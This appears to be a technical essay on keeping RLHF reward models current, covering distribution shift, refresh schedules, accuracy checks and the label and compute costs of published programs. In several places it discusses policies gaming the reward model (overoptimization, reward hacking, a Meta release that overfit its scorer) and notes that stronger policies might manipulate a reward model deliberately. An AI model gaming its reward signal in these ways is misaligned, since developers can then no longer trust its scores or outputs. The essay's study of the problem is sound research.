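# The labeling and compute costs of keeping a learned reward model current

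## Why a learned reward model goes out of date and what refreshing it involves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognize but can't define with a formula, such as how helpful an answer is or how good a story is. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every response during training, so they judge a sample, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores responses during training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

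A reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people judged. Training changes the policy's responses, so the reward model goes out of date. Keeping it current takes new judgments and more compute.

### Labels, reward model, policy training

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. According to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers continue past this stage because good example answers are expensive and, for tone or creativity, no single answer is correct. Comparing two candidates is also much easier than writing an ideal one.

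In the first step of RLHF proper, the policy produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Each pick is a preference label. The label is a relative judgment, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer may itself be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

In the second step developers take a language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a rater will prefer response A to response B:

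$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one story 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first story 82 times in 100. The training loss for one label is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. If the rater did choose the first story, the loss is about 0.20; if the rater chose the second, it is about 1.70. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring the average loss down.

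The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore treat relative rewards as the only thing that comparisons can identify. When one reward model replaces another, the two have no common zero, so a higher average score under the new model is no evidence that the policy has improved.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses (each one a rollout), the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for straying, so that the policy π maximizes

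$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, typically the supervised model it started as. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. A high β keeps the policy near the responses that people labeled, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

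### Where the scores go wrong

For some tasks a program can replace the reward model. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good. In story writing, code can check almost nothing that matters, so a learned score is the only reward available unless a person judges each story.

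In a hypothetical example, the starting policy writes flat stories, and raters comparing two of them tend to pick the one with more sensory detail. The reward model fits these labels well by giving detail a high score. Policy training then shifts probability toward increasingly detailed stories, until every paragraph is full of smells and textures and no plot is left. No rater compared two stories like these, but the reward model still scores them highly because more detail did mean a better story across the range that people labeled.

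This is called distribution shift, because developers fitted the reward model to one distribution of responses and are using it on another. It is worse than a random shift because an optimizer that selects for high scores picks both good stories and stories the reward model overrates. The policy therefore moves toward the reward model's errors, specifically responses it scores too high. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

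One might hope to prevent this by collecting many more labels at the start. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why that need not work. Write π¹ for the starting policy and πⁱ for the policy after some updates. Unlimited labels on π¹'s responses lead to the parameters θ°, the best possible fit for π¹. What training needs at the later stage is θ*, the best fit for πⁱ. By the definition of a best fit,

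$$L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

where L is the expected loss on responses from πⁱ, and the two sides are typically equal only at the first update. Extra labels from the starting policy bring the estimate closer to θ° and leave this gap alone. The argument does depend on a premise, namely that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, unlimited labels would find it and θ° would serve for every policy. For the quality of stories the premise is hard to doubt.

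Researchers have known since the start of RLHF for language models that a policy can drift away from the data its reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described this shift and countered it by gathering labels throughout policy training. Doing so mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks, so the harm from a stale reward model depends on the task. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still attributes reward hacking to this drift when the reward model is fixed.

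*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model is meant to hold engaging conversations, and no automatic check exists for that. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for the successful releases. In a seven-day test on real users, however, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team's explanation is that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. One bad release cannot establish the cause, but the explanation is consistent with version 12 winning only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers.

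### One refresh, step by step

A refresh is one round of collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and updating the reward model with them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes the full loop. The developer trains the reward model on the data set D_t, trains the policy against that model, samples new pairs from the policy, has people label them, and adds them to D_t to form D_{t+1}. The developer has choices to make at each step.

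The first step is to sample new stories by giving the story prompts to the current policy, which now writes over-detailed stories. People then compare these stories. Responses from the current policy or a very recent version are on-policy data, though Lambert observes that practitioners use the term loosely, for anything from the current family of models. The loss depends only on the difference between the two stories' scores, so a pair of equally over-detailed stories teaches the reward model nothing about too much detail. The procedure in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, gets some variety by drawing the two responses from different model variants and varying the randomness of the sampling.

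People then label the pairs. For Llama 2, Meta collected labels in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered new labels on the latest model's outputs, explaining that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of output the reward model wasn't trained on.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways to use old labels when retraining a reward model over four rounds: train on the newest labels only, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on everything. Training on everything gave the best policies, but the training set grows with each round. If every round adds a batch of the same size, training on everything processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches over four rounds, compared with four for training on the newest labels alone.

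The last step is to update the policy, which can either resume from its current parameters or restart from the supervised model. Resuming saves compute but keeps whatever the policy learned from the stale reward model, in our case the habit of burying the plot. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that resumed after overoptimizing did not recover. Restarting was the most robust choice, although it discards earlier gains along with the damage. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement and worked better with a larger reward model. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), and the labels came from a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for human raters, so the ranking may not carry over to large systems. Meta also restarts when it updates its chat characters, taking each version from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1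 checkpoint through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Old samples can also be worth keeping when training the policy. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

Refreshing a reward model does not guarantee that its errors will be repaired. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that the policy generates the data on which the reward model will next train, and that ordinary policy training ignores this influence. They derive the missing term in the policy's gradient and argue that without it, the policy can produce poor outputs with high scores, and retraining on those outputs then reinforces the errors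 behind the scores. In their tests on small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, with diminishing gains after the third. The two findings are compatible. Refreshing usually seems to help, but a reward model too small for the task may keep making the same mistake even after repeated retraining.

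### Offline, periodic and online schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes three schedules by how often the loop runs.

On an offline schedule, developers collect all labels on the starting policy's responses, fit the reward model once and train the policy once, without refreshing the reward model.

A periodic schedule divides the labeling into blocks. After each block, developers fit a new reward model to all labels so far, train a new policy from the starting point, and use that policy to write the responses for the next block. In the DeepMind experiments, a block held 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. Shorter blocks give better policies but require training both models more often.

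An online schedule updates both models slightly after every batch, without retraining either from scratch. The 64 new labels update the reward model, the reward model updates the policy, and the updated policy generates the next responses. Ackermann and colleagues call full retraining after every policy update infeasible, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls even retraining at each iteration "computationally prohibitive". Earlier versions of online schedules tended to collapse after some number of batches, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal.

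Their raters, however, were simulated and answered at once. By Lambert's account, vendors deliver human labels weekly under contracts that might run for six weeks, and work in high-demand areas such as mathematics must be booked weeks ahead. A developer who buys labels this way has to update the reward model periodically, even if the algorithm allows online updates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* came close to an online schedule with real people by retraining the reward model 19 times during a single policy run and pausing the run whenever the labelers fell behind. It scheduled three quarters of the labels due after the start of the run to be collected by the halfway point.

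Many papers call a policy "online" if it trains on its own fresh samples, even when the reward model stays fixed for the whole run, so the term does not imply that the reward model is refreshed.

### The four cost items

The costs of keeping a reward model current are human labels, AI labels, training and running reward models, and repeated policy training. The number of refreshes and the difficulty of the outputs affect some of these costs more than others.

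Every refresh needs a new set of human labels, and each label costs more when the outputs are harder to judge. A rater can compare two limericks in a minute, but comparing two long stories with intricate plots may take an hour and require a more skilled rater.

AI labels are judgments that a language model makes instead of a person. Their number also grows with each refresh. The cost of each label is the cost of the computing time it takes. This rises with the length of the responses and the amount of reasoning the judging model writes before it decides, but it starts far below the cost of an hour of an expert's time.

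The developer trains the reward model again at every refresh, so total training compute grows with the number of refreshes, and faster than proportionally if the developer trains on all the old labels each time. The compute needed to run the reward model depends on the total amount of policy training and the length of the responses, because the model scores every rollout. Ten refreshes within one long run need not increase that compute.

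The cost of policy training depends on whether the developer resumes or restarts training after each refresh of the reward model. Resuming only interrupts a run that the developer would have paid for anyway. Restarting was the safer choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but it requires a whole new run, with all its rollouts and scores, so computing costs grow with every refresh.

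## Choosing how often to refresh

Refreshing too early means paying for labels, and perhaps a new policy run, while the old reward model still works. If a developer waits too long, training uses compute to raise a score that no longer tracks quality, and it may produce a policy that further training can't repair. The right interval depends on how quickly the reward model loses accuracy, which developers can measure during a run, and on how much each further refresh improves the policy, which researchers have studied mostly in simulation.

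### Signs that a refresh is due

The most direct test is to have people label pairs of responses from the current policy and count how often the reward model scores the response they chose higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Nie and colleagues ran this test on four batches of labels for Meta's chat characters. Each row below is a reward model trained on all labels up to its date, and each column is a batch they tested it on.

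| Last labels in training | Sept 23, 2024 | Oct 18 | Nov 18 | Dec 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Oct 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Nov 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Dec 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In less than a month, the September model's accuracy on new labels fell by 15 points. On pairs from live chats between annotators and the characters, it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. A reward model retrained with the October batch reached 72.1%, so that batch was not simply harder. But users' prompts probably changed too, so the policy's drift may not explain the whole drop.

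A large drop in the reward model's accuracy takes few labels to detect. With n labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 labels. Distinguishing a drop of three percentage points from sampling error takes roughly 1,000 labels. The developer can add these labels to the training set afterwards, so little of the money spent on them is wasted.

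But noise in the labels can hide a real difference. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Against one annotator's choices, the reward model's accuracy barely changed with training, starting at 59.0% and ending between 58.9% and 60.2% depending on the training data. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same models improved from 66.8% to about 71%. A reliable test set may therefore need three labels per pair, including for pairs the developer discards because the annotators disagree. Average accuracy also weights every pair equally, while policy training selects the responses with the highest scores. A reward model could rank typical stories well and still fail on the few most detailed ones, so some of the test pairs should come from the top of the score range.

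Another sign is a widening gap between how often the reward model prefers a new policy to its predecessor and how often people do, which suggests overoptimization. A steady gap is tolerable. Before Meta's public launch, the reward model preferred each new version 53.6 to 57.6% of the time, while human annotators did so only 50.2 to 52.5% of the time. After version 12 failed, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate and a target of 60%. Checking the ceiling takes no labels, but the 65% figure is based on one bad release. Distinguishing a human win rate of 52% from an even split takes about 2,400 comparisons. Human comparisons can also miss overoptimization, because raters who skim may rate the over-detailed stories as highly as the reward model does, leaving no gap.

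Meta's last check is a week-long test on real users, which gives the new model 10% of traffic and compares it with an equal control group. The test needs no raters, but the developer gets the result only after paying for the training, and the test measures engagement, which is not the same as quality.

Tracking KL divergence takes almost no extra compute, because a KL penalty already requires the probabilities that go into it. But the divergence doesn't show whether the change in the policy did harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting any reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

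The remaining signal is disagreement among several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines such models to make policy training more cautious, but the spread of their scores can also show where the existing labels don't determine the right score. Measuring this spread requires no new labels. It multiplies the compute needed to train reward models and score rollouts, although a developer can limit the scoring to a few hundred rollouts. Models trained on the same labels also tend to share mistakes. For example, if no labeled pair contains an over-detailed story, all of the models may learn that more detail is better. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, though high disagreement is still a good reason to buy labels.

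Counting stylistic features such as emojis costs even less, but the results are equally ambiguous. The share of Meta's responses that contained emojis spiked in versions 11 and 12. Version 12 failed, but version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so an alarm based on emojis alone would have stopped one of the best releases. It makes sense to monitor the cheap signals continuously and buy a batch of test labels when one of them changes.

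### How far a policy can move on one reward model

The best-known measurements of overoptimization date from 2022. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found human labels too expensive, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

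Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. A larger α means a steeper early rise, and a larger β means an earlier and sharper decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

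As an invented example, take α = 0.52 and β = 0.20. The gold reward peaks at 0.99, when the KL divergence is about 25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Lowering β by a tenth, to 0.18, raises the peak to 1.19 and moves it to about 44 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make a much longer run safe, but a small error in estimating β can also make a schedule based on this formula badly wrong.

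In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and nearly the same α, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, while making four passes over the same labels did not. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so there is no sign that the larger one needed an earlier refresh, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

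Developers can't transfer a KL limit from one optimization method to another. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 responses moves the policy only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning can move it hundreds of nats.

The curve can also be used without a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and applied the curve to methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

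Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of refreshing. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The gain over a single round is βd log k. Going from one round to two thus adds as much as going from four to eight. A planner can take this one step further. If each round costs c, in the same units as the gold reward, then βd log k − ck is largest at k = βd/c, which makes the best interval

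$$\frac{d}{k} = \frac{c}{\beta}$$

The best interval between refreshes does not depend on the length of the run. It halves if the cost of a refresh halves, and it is longer for a more robust reward model, which has a lower β.

The prediction suggests the direction of the effects but is not a way to calculate a schedule. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. They expected it to fail for very short intervals. They also noted that refreshing does not reduce the losses that α reflects, such as those from random noise in the scores.

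Would a bigger initial purchase of labels let the developer postpone the first refresh? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Intuitively, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy gets no information about any others, so at best it can pick the best of these. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of N draws grows only as the square root of log N. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats.

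Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold reward closely, although plain log M did nearly as well for the smallest reward model. The peak grows very slowly under either formula, so buying many more labels at the start is an expensive way to delay a refresh. The result does not establish how much a refresh gains, because the theory assumes that pairs are chosen without information about their quality. Labeling the outputs of an improved policy does use such information. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

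### Four rounds of refreshing in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran the multi-round experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for later work. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public data set for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, the current 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs) on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They measured quality on 2,000 unseen instructions and ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that they could run with only four.

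In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance under every method of combining the labels.

The advantage of training on all past labels was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone. But by the fourth round the winning method had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000, so the comparison mixes the effect of keeping old labels with the effect of having more labels. Wolf and colleagues also connect the result to the amount of data. A thousand comparisons is below the 2,000 that the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed before they began to learn. The models differ, so that threshold may not carry over, but old labels could matter less to a developer who buys 20,000 per round. Meta's results at a larger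 scale suggest that keeping old labels at least does no harm. As Meta added later batches to the training set, accuracy on the September labels stayed between 71.5 and 74.2%.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry information forward through the reward models. They scored responses with the average score from all the models so far, the lowest score, or the score from a single model made by averaging their parameters. At 70 million parameters, none of these clearly improved on using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, by the fourth round, using the average or lowest score came close to the results of training on all labels, but both methods require running up to four reward models on every rollout.

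The policy's starting point matters most for timing. Policies that resumed from their latest parameters overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of entropy: after long optimization the policy's responses vary so little that reinforcement learning has few alternatives to select from. The blended starting point for round k was

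$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

where η = 1 means resuming fully. Blending did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly. A developer who resumes should therefore refresh well before quality peaks. One who restarts can afford to run past the peak, because the overrun costs compute and leaves no lasting damage.

Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. The researchers detected it by comparing the whole distribution of learned scores with the distribution of gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

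The experiment can't determine the best refresh interval. Every round had 6,000 training steps and 1,000 new labels, so more rounds always meant more labels. The diminishing gains after the third round are evidence only about rounds of that size, and twelve shorter rounds might have done better or worse than four.

### Short intervals against long ones

Ackermann and colleagues varied the interval between reward model updates, using a summarization policy with 1 billion parameters. They retrained the reward model by reweighting old labels, without collecting new ones. Longer intervals gave better final results, and retraining after every 10,000 samples was significantly worse. The likely reason involves the value function, an auxiliary model that estimates how much reward to expect. The policy update uses these estimates to favor responses that score above them. A new reward model makes the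 estimates wrong, and the error stayed high until the policy had trained on about 20,000 samples, so an interval of 10,000 never gave the value function enough time to adjust. The short interval did give better results early in training, so it may suit a developer who can do only a little policy training.

They also varied the number of rounds. The win rate was 59.7% with no retraining, and 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with two, three, four and five rounds. If gains followed log k, as in the 2022 formula, a first gain of 8.9 points would lead to further gains of 5.2, 3.7 and 2.9 points. The actual gains were 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5. Together with the flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw, this suggests that returns fall at least as fast as the formula predicts. The mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because win rates can't exceed 100% and this was a single run.

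In the DeepMind experiments of Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, shorter intervals gave better policies. The two results are compatible because each refresh at DeepMind added new labels on the current policy's responses, while a refresh in the summarization experiment disturbed training and added no new judgments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input but no new preference labels. Such updates may help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but they can't supply missing information about preferences, such as the fact that readers dislike stories without a plot.

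Frequent updating does not remove the risk that Gauthier and colleagues identified. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a policy and its evaluator can come to share blind spots. A test set from outside the loop, such as pairs that include stories by people or unrelated models, gives the developer some chance of noticing them.

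Nie and colleagues at Meta provide the most detailed evidence on refresh frequency for large models with real users. They released eight model versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, and seven of them raised engagement. They report no comparison with a faster or slower schedule, but they did test the age of the prompts used in policy training. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised engagement depth by 10.6% over training on prompts from earlier versions. Refreshing the prompts requires no preference labels, so a developer can do it more often than refreshing the reward model.

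Simulations probably make short intervals look better than they would be with human raters. If the policy keeps training while people label the pairs, the finished labels describe an older version. A gold model is also correct by definition. Wolf and colleagues used one 17 times the size of the policy, and people judging a frontier model's work have no comparable advantage. Gao and colleagues noted that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for policies that can. A stronger policy might therefore need earlier refreshes, or might gain less from each one.

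A developer can instead find the interval by measurement. In a pilot run, the developer saves the policy at several KL distances, has people compare each saved version with the starting policy, and notes where the human win rate stops rising. A few hundred comparisons per version will roughly locate the peak. The developer then restarts from the supervised model and plans the first refresh somewhat before that point. Every refresh can also test the interval without extra labels, because the developer can measure the outgoing reward model's accuracy on the new labels before training on them. The next interval can be longer if that accuracy is close to what the model achieved on held-out labels from its own batch, but accuracy close to 50% means the refresh came too late.

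## How many new human labels a refresh takes and what they cost

Published programs have collected from about 3,000 to 250,000 human labels between one reward model and the next. Much of that range reflects how many labelers a developer could hire, so past programs are a poor guide to how many labels a reward model needs. The price per label varies even more. A choice between two short video clips once cost less than a cent, while an expert's judgment of a long answer can plausibly cost $75.

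### What published programs collected

The practice of refreshing a reward model with new labels predates RLHF for language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. They used 700 human labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A quarter of the robot labels and 500 of the Atari labels compared clips of an untrained policy. People supplied the rest during training, at a declining rate. For Atari, the rate after T frames was roughly proportional to

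$$\frac{5\times 10^6}{T + 5\times 10^6}$$

The labeling rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. The total number of labels after T frames grows as log(1 + T/(5×10⁶)), so late in training each doubling of the run's length takes about the same number of new labels. The schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model early and correcting it when the policy reached new situations. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

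For language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used 5,000 labels for its style tasks and up to 60,000 for summarization. Labelers picked the best of four texts, which spread the time spent reading each prompt over more candidates. The 19 retrainings were evenly spaced by label count, so each added at most about 3,200 labels. To measure agreement, 5% of the questions went to five labelers each, so 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 different questions.

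Fresh labels seem to have been worth collecting in summarization. Raters compared two policies, each trained with 60,000 labels. They preferred the one whose labels were collected throughout training to the one whose labels all covered the starting model's outputs, on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. But training runs varied a lot. On the Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

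The OpenAI team nevertheless concluded that continuous collection was too hard. A bug in labeling, reward model training or policy training stopped all three, and the team could often find it only by switching back to offline training. Quality control was even harder. The vendor, Scale AI, mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but it had built them from the starting policy's outputs, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed. And by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's labels.

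The summarization policies copied whole sentences from their sources, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The team suspected that some labelers had mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. It recommended collecting labels in periodic batches, which leaves time to check each batch before using it. The developer also has to replace the test questions with each batch, or workers may learn to recognize them.

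By 2022 Anthropic was refreshing its reward model about once a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers first made 86,000 comparisons of a starting model's responses, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 while trying to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of several responses, most often 16. Workers then made 54,000 comparisons involving responses selected this way. A final 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, used responses from RLHF policies that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks, or about 4,400 labels per refresh.

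Anthropic also tested whether newer labels were more useful than old ones. It trained one policy using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another using the same number drawn equally from all three stages, so about 29,000 of the second policy's labels were newer. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence that developers should not spend the whole label budget at the start. The test doesn't show why the newer labels helped, because the later responses were both better and closer to what the policy would produce.

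Meta's purchase for *Llama 2* was almost nine times as large, at 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and 55% of the total arrived in the final four. Meta says the batches grew because it added annotators and they became faster with practice. The batch sizes therefore reflect how much labor was available, not how many labels a refresh requires. Meta numbered five RLHF versions of the model, so it collected an average of about 284,000 labels per version. It used these labels to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

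Meta started its reward models with about 1.5 million comparisons from public data sets, so it did not have to buy those labels. It kept them in the training mix afterwards, having seen no harm from them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) bases its theoretical setting on this arrangement, combining a fixed pool of existing comparisons with a growing set of new ones.

| Program | Human labels collected | Labels that started the reward model | Labels per later round | Share collected after the start |
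|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots (2017) | 700 per task | 175 | continuous, declining | 75% |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari (2017) | 5,500 per game | 500 | continuous, declining | 91% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, summarization (2019) | up to 60,000 | not given | at most 3,200 | unknown |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) | 162,000 | 86,000 | 54,000, then about 4,400 a week | 47% |
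| *Llama 2* (2023) | 1,418,091 | 5,561 in the first batch, plus public data | 17,072 to 249,356 | up to 99.6% |

The Llama 2 share is an upper limit because Meta collected 14 batches but trained only five RLHF versions, so some later batches probably contained responses from the same policies as earlier ones. The Anthropic share falls to 14% of all labels, or 19% of the helpfulness labels, if only labels on responses from the RLHF policies count as part of a refresh. Even so, these programs generally collected about half of their labels or more after the first reward model existed.

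*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) followed the same pattern on a smaller scale outside language modeling, training an agent in a virtual world to build towers on request. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation, had people annotate them, and trained a first reward model. They then added annotated episodes from the improved agent and trained again. They left open how performance depends on the amount of data and how best to alternate collection with training.

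All of these counts are several years old, and little comparable information has appeared since. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preferences for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models isn't publicly known either. A planner therefore can't look up how many human labels a leading lab now buys for each refresh.

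### How large a batch to order

The batch of new labels has to be large enough to change the reward model's scores where they are wrong. Suppose a developer has 140,000 old labels on stories and adds 4,400 on over-detailed ones. If training weights every label equally, the new labels get 3% of the total weight. A large reward model may still learn from them, because over-detailed stories differ from the earlier ones, but a small model may continue to reward detail.

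The problem grows with every round. If batches are the same size, the newest one falls from half of all purchased labels in the second round to only 7% in the fourteenth. Meta's batches grew, so the newest was still 18% of the total in its last week. A cheaper remedy is to give new labels more weight. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels for this reason, and Anthropic's successful mixture gave each stage of collection a third of the data. But reweighting can't add information that the new labels lack, and extra passes over the same labels did not help in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

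The breadth of the task matters at least as much. For the style tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, results were similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels and got worse only with fewer than 5,000. Each of those tasks required a single quality, such as a cheerful continuation. A general chat assistant has to answer almost any request, and the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with the full 1.4 million labels. Even then, the improvement from buying more labels may not be worth the cost.

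Developers also need labels for testing. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch, which would be 18% of its first batch but 0.4% of its last. Refreshing in small, frequent batches therefore uses a larger share of the labeling budget for testing.

For a single kind of output, such as stories, 5,000 to 10,000 labels is a reasonable first batch. This is a judgment based on published programs, none of which systematically varied the size of a refresh with human labelers. The developer can check whether the batch was large enough by training one reward model on half of the new labels and another on all of them. If the second is no more accurate on held-out new pairs, the next batch can be smaller. In simulation, the requirement can be much lower than in older programs. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline training on 200,000.

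### The price of one usable label

Four quantities determine the price:

$$\text{price per usable label} = \frac{w \times (m/60) \times a}{s}$$

Here w is the hourly rate the developer pays, including the vendor's margin; m is the minutes per comparison; a is the number of annotators who judge each pair; and s is the share of pairs that pass quality control.

The robot and Atari experiments are an extreme case. Christiano and colleagues needed only about five hours of labor for 5,000 labels, because contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, the labels cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each. A day of Atari training cost about $25 in compute, so labels and compute already cost roughly the same.

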